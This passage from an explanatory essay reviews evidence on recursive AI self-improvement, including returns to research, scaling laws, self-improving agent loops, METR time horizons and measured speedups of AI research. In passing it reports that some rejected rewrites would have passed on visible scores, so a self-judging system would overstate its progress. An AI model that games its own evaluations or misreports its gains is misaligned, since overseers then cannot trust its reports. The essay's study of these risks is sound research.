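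The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Because the largest models grew so quickly, these experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. Their price rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace them with labour. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they make experiments cheaper but raise the effective size of the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

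The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and the data aren't sufficient to determine which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose importance the second version is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

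The first estimate is fragile too. σ falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used. It falls to 0.89, below the critical value, when the price of computing is calculated differently. At 0.89, even the more favourable version would rule out an explosion on fixed chips unless ideas got easier to find, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar.

The most useful evidence would show how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a developer can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one at full size. This fixed thousandfold saving would raise the ceiling in the second version but not remove it. Removing it would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results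 from very small models, but regard the question as open.

### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, which complicates every estimate of r. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by building small models with and without the main inventions of the period.

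The inventions the researchers tested made small models only 7.9 times as efficient when combined, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than the published figure.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a saving of 352 times for the early transformers. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data also helps more in larger runs, and it adds another factor of 3.7.

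The reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold with the smaller improvements included. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on size make up 88 percent of it. The switch to transformers alone accounts for 72 percent, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* put its share at about 20 percent. The reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. It also stops in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

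This is evidence for one form of the popular claim about size, because developers with larger training runs gain more from the same idea. However, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be growth in computing power. The computing power used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the measured advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with it, even in years when nobody improved the transformer. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

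If computing power stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues add that new algorithms would also be harder to discover, because some of the best ones may show little benefit until someone tries them in a large run.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for r. Cunningham and colleagues put Gundlach and colleagues' rates of progress at about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the small-run rate were right, and the same correction applied to Ho and Whitfill's figures, their central estimates of r would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.5 and 0.8. These lower estimates are probably too pessimistic for a leading developer, which already has enough chips for large runs and so would get the full benefit of a new algorithm as soon as it found one. Correcting for later training and better tools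 would roughly double r, which is about as large a change in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Newer estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking how much a more capable AI speeds up research now. Their model multiplies three quantities: how much AI efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if chips and staff don't grow. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

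They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise research productivity 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold rise that the threshold requires. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the 9 percent figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

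The first of the three quantities corresponds to r, except that it counts all research inputs, not only labour. Its value is very uncertain. Published figures show efficiency growing 3-fold to 10-fold a year, staff at leading companies 2-fold to 3-fold, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, which puts the ratio anywhere between about 0.9 and 3.3, depending on which figures one uses. A better estimate would require data on how companies divide their research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing goes to running AI systems as researchers.

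Their model also allows growth to speed up temporarily. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. By Amdahl's law, perfecting a part that takes half the computing can at most double the efficiency of the whole, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the rest. A rise in the growth rate over a year or two would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

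A developer can also add to its stock of chips, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the effect of the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone were not enough. The economic loops are slower because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time. They also make computing shortages and the dependence of algorithms on large training runs less of an obstacle for a company that keeps expanding.

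Before full automation, the kind of improvement matters too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that let AI do more work on the same chips from gains that let it take over tasks only people could do before. Research needs all of its tasks done, so running more copies helps less and less while people remain the bottleneck. The paper's model describes the second kind of gain with an elasticity μ. If μ is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the share of tasks that still need people. By design, the model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

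## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

Estimates of r rely on records of past research, most of it by people. Researchers can test self-improvement more directly by building small loops in which an AI system improves its own answers or code. They can then vary the size of the model, the number of rounds or the number of agents and see how the results change.

### What larger models gain from more computing

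The best-established link between size and performance is the scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as developers put more resources into training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the error of language models in predicting text fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing used. For computing C, the exponent was about 0.05:

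error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. In the table, a model starts with an error of 100 after one unit of computing.

| Total computing | Error | Computing added in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 89 | 9 |
| 100 | 79 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 900 |

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by 11 percent, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. A developer with a fixed number of chips would wait ten times as long for each improvement as for the last, so making models larger can't produce acceleration by itself. Even a steady percentage improvement requires exponentially growing computing power.

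Small drops in error can still greatly improve what a model can do. The law also describes models that people design and train, so it does not show whether a larger model is better at improving itself.

### Models that learn from their own answers

A model can learn from its own answers if it can tell the good ones from the bad. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models of different sizes do this. Each model answered every question 128 times and graded its own answers. The researchers kept the answers with good grades and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. The difference, which they call the generation-verification gap, is roughly what the model could gain by training on the kept answers.

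They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the answers it keeps are correct. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the relative gap is 25 percent, because choosing among its answers cut the error rate from 40 percent to 30 percent, a reduction of one quarter.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing. When models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap (the share of its errors that a model can remove) rose steadily with the computing used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises with the logarithm of that computing, which would mean that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the gap. Larger models would then improve themselves faster, but the effect of size would be weak,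 much like the effect of population size on large populations of bacteria.

The absolute gap showed no such trend. In the Qwen-2 family of models, it was 0.6 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.8 at 1.5 billion, 2.0 at 7 billion and 2.1 at 72 billion. Larger models make fewer errors to begin with, so a two-point gain removes a larger share of their errors.

Song and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. A stronger grader widened the gap, but a stronger answerer narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to spot. A self-improving system gets better at both answering and grading, so its better grading may only keep up with its subtler mistakes.

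Size mattered most on small sudoku puzzles, where only models with at least 70 billion parameters improved. The largest Qwen-2 model solved about 9 percent of the puzzles, but 26 percent of the answers it kept after checking them were correct. Size made almost no difference on trivia questions. Every model gained less than one percentage point, probably because a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question also can't check the answer.

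Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on answers the models had generated and selected themselves, and each round brought less improvement than the last. The gap in quality between the selected answers and the models' average answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at a similar rate at every model size, so the larger models could not keep improving for longer.

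The models' answers also became less varied. After training, they were more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Something similar happens in Lo and Zhao's model when the evaluator has the wrong target. The loop also took in no outside information, whereas an AGI could run experiments and learn from the results.

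A self-improvement loop can work with a strong model and fail with a weaker one. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, which starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs. They applied this program to itself without changing the model. With GPT-4, successive versions of the program became better, on average, at improving solutions to a test problem, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they became worse. Two models are too few to show how the rate of improvement depends on size, but the result fits the sudoku experiment, in which self-improvement began only above a certain level of ability.

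### Agents that rewrite their own code

More recent systems can change much more of their own scaffold, the software around the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers two terms for comparing them. A system's mutable scope is the set of things it can modify. Loop closure is how far it sets its own tasks, judges the results and adopts changes without outside help.

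In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes only to the parts of a program that people have marked, and an automatic test written by people scores each version. The models and the test stay fixed during a search. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. It also made a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened their training by 1 percent.

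AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in that last result it helped speed up the training of the models it depends on, but the gain was small. The two percentages imply that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only about 5 percent. These are also separate results, not successive rounds of one process, so they can't show whether gains grow from round to round.

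The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and Müller's group disagreed about, runs in rounds. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent examines its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model inside the agents, the rules for choosing agents from the archive and the tests stay fixed.

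After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed, which lets us estimate how much the self-improvement contributed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 problems, so they are higher than the score on the full test.

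| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| System always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| System always modifies the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points even when the original agent made every change, and by another 11 when improved agents made the changes. Self-improvement therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gain, and ordinary search with a fixed improver accounts for the rest. The archive mattered even more, since without it one bad change could spoil all the later ones and the score barely rose.

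Some evidence suggests that the agents became better at modifying themselves. When the original agent made every change, 33 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51 percent in the full system, and gains tapered off sooner. But Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The score also can't exceed 100 percent, which makes it a poor measure of accelerating growth.

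Many of the improvements were familiar engineering. The agents learned to edit individual lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. Part of the higher score may come from the additional computing that extra attempts use.

The SWE-bench improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of the problems, while the starting agent solved 19 percent. The Polyglot improvements, which the system had found using the model o3-mini, raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent. Much of the original Polyglot gain may have come from working around weaknesses of o3-mini.

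The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that this is not always true, and that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses the mismatch. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), this successor guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This separates present fitness from the capacity to adapt, as the yeast researchers did when they looked for genes that affect adaptation. Another successor, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets agents rewrite the procedure that decides what to change next, which was fixed in the original system.

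### Seven improvements in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that tests self-improvement on AI research tasks and controls for spending. In the inner loop, an agent works on tasks such as training models and writing better algorithms, with a fixed budget for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The system keeps a rewrite only if it improves the average score on hidden tests. The language models, tasks, budgets and rule for accepting changes stay fixed.

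In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The system accepted only two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. Higher scores are better in every row.

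| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation problems) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Progress slowed on all four benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, the first 47 steps added 177 points and the next 38 added 77. On the other three, the agents had made essentially all of their gains by step 47. The starting agent put its full history into every request to the language model, while the final agent used a short summary, which made requests up to about 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. An agent can make a saving that large only once, which partly explains the slowdown.

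The comparison with two years of human work also makes the system look faster than it was. The engineers' own agent did the rewriting in the outer loop, so the run depended on those two years of work. Each rewrite built on the last, but the improved agents never took over the rewriting during the eight days.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were almost the same, 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to show a real difference, and more runs would have been too expensive. AIDE² is good evidence that an AI system can improve a research agent, but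 not yet that the improved agent makes further improvements faster.

The experiment also shows that a better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. Scaffold improvements may therefore help less as the model gets stronger.

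Hidden tests were important to the result. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had looked like improvements according to the scores the agents could see. A system that used those scores to evaluate itself would have accepted those rewrites and overstated its rate of progress.

### More agents on the same problem

The simplest way to use many agents is to let them vote. If each is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Beyond 101, extra agents can add almost nothing. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. Copies of one model benefit less from voting because their errors aren't independent.

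Voting is even less attractive on a fixed budget. AIDE² proposed three versions of a majority vote, and the best scored 0.031 below the agent it would have replaced. According to the system's own analyses, this was because the extra model calls used up money that could have paid for more search. In Lo and Zhao's theory, too, there is a best number of variants to make when search is costly.

Agents can also divide up the work and exchange results. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Chen Qian and colleagues (2025) built networks of up to more than a thousand agents that refined one another's work. As the number of agents grew, the quality of the work rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

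Whether a team of AI agents helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on equal budgets. A team with a coordinator did about 80 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks.

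This agrees with Amdahl's law about which tasks benefit, but the law doesn't account for the losses. Its formula assumes that extra workers at worst make no difference. Real agents spend part of their budget on messages and can pass errors to one another, so a larger group can do worse than a single agent. Experiments with a few agents or a thousand don't settle how millions would perform, particularly if those millions were better at organising themselves.

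### Open-ended research

All these self-improvement loops depend on tasks that a computer can score. Much of AI research cannot be scored this way, because researchers must also choose a question, decide what would count as an answer and recognise when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using research questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

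For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional credit for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, apart from a fault in the scaffold that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of hours of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

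The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. This counts against the idea that more computing automatically means faster research, since agents also need to judge which experiments are worth running.

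The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues think developers could use a reliable reviewer to train better research agents. They can't yet tell whether this reviewer was reliable, since both papers were poor and it might have rejected good ones too.

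Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original scaffold probably didn't cause them. Newer models may do better. The researchers also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If most of it is raising measurable scores, loops like AIDE² could speed up much of it even if these failures persist.

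An AGI, by definition, could do open-ended research, so these failures show that the tested agents were not AGIs and reveal little about how fast one would improve. The self-improvement loops are limited in a different way, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only the scaffold while the model stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because of its cost and complexity. A loop that stalls with a fixed model might keep improving if the system could train a better one. Each round would take much longer, though, since AIDE² tried a new scaffold about every two hours, while training a leading model can take months.

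These experiments also cover too small a range to show the shape of the growth curve. The score that AIDE² used to select its agents rose by only 11 percent over the whole run.

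## Measurements of AI progress and of AI's share in it

Researchers have tracked the leading AI models for years. Their records cover a far wider range of ability than the self-improvement experiments do, so they are better for detecting a change in the rate of improvement. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

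A single test soon stops being useful for tracking AI, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests instead. When the same models have taken two tests, their results show how much harder one is than the other, so researchers can put all the tests and models on one scale.

Since 2024 the best score has risen at a steady pace of about 14 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that this is nearly twice the pace before 2024.

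Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model goes with a gain of about 15 points. The best models have therefore improved each year about as much as they would have with ten times the computing and unchanged methods. Two trends roughly account for this. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and by one estimate better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year. Together these are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in computing, which predicts a gain of 16 to 18 points a year. The match is about as close as one could expect, since estimates of training computing after 2024 are uncertain.

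A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in what researchers call "effective compute", the product of computing power and efficiency. The public record thus shows that the growth rate rose once, around 2024, and did not keep rising afterward.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or computer security. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

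p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could solve them at the same time. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always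 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Other estimates are near four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on which doubling time it uses.

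| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 5,000-fold |

A shorter recent doubling time suggests that growth has been faster than exponential. METR tested this by comparing how well an exponential curve, a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time, fit the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. However, the comparison doesn't include most of the models that make the recent trend look steep, because they were released later.

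Those recent values are also the least reliable. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

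The same proportional increase in the horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's underlying ability improved at a constant rate, its horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and its progress would then appear to slow down.

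In November 2026, METR released a new version, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

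### The shape depends on the scale

Progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, a player rated D Elo points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1, if we ignore draws. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year and tenfold every eight years.

Changing the measurement scale can even create a singularity. For example, a system might make mistakes on 10 percent of its tasks, with its error rate falling by one percentage point a year.

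| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The second column rises steadily. The third is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year ten, though the system only stops making mistakes that year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. The first equations for black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

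Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the third column. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be unable to learn from a few examples or keep learning on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. Ord also thinks an infinite horizon would be unlikely to bring ever shorter rounds of self-improvement, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks, not the speed of the work.

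The writer Kevin Kelly objects to putting intelligence on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published on The Technium before the rise of today's language models, he argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Nor can anyone rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. In Kelly's view, AI will produce many new kinds of mind, better than ours in some ways and worse in others, and engineers will have to trade one ability against another.

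Kelly also found no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources that went into it, was growing exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity, told him that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms, so the levels themselves rise linearly. The Epoch index has since followed much the same pattern, rising 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. METR's horizons do grow exponentially, but only if a ten-hour task counts as ten times a one-hour task.

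The weak results on judgement support Kelly's view that a single number hides large differences between abilities. But they don't rule out fast self-improvement, because that needs only the abilities used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. They consider this the more likely outcome in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress where results are hard to check.

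### How much of the work AI does

AI companies measure AI's contribution to their research in several ways. All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

| Company | What it measures | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
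| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | From 1% or less early in 2026 to 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run AI for coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The first figure is the most quoted but the least informative about speed. If writing code takes up a third of a researcher's time, and AI does 80 percent of it instantly, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of less than 1.4 times. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since a program can get longer without getting better.

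The third figure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe it as counting work that AI completes on its own while people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how well they judge their own contribution. The figure also doesn't show how important each piece of work was. A company could give AI a quarter of its tasks while people still do the ones that determine how fast it advances.

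Anthropic has also tested research judgement directly by comparing Claude's decisions about what to do next with its researchers' decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. This is evidence that models are improving at the kind of judgement that agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Choosing a good next step is still easier than running a project for months, where an early error can spoil all the later work.

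OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

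Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had helped.

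### Has AI research sped up?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speedup caused by AI. Two months later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results from unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees.

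*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, though the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

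METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. People remain in charge, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

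The index is roughly logarithmic, so a doubled slope means that annual growth in effective compute has more than doubled. On Epoch's public version, going from 15 points a year to 28 would mean that effective compute was growing about 75-fold a year instead of tenfold. Faster-than-exponential growth requires this kind of rise in the percentage growth rate, but a single step up to a new constant rate would look the same.

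The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests cover tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves fastest. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

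The unreleased models help explain why the public index looks steady. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic's published estimate had been 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models. Three of these newer models finished training between July and October, roughly one a month, but their development may have overlapped, so we can't infer the generation time from that rate.

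Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions as a way to keep other companies from learning how to go faster. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

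In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. He attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

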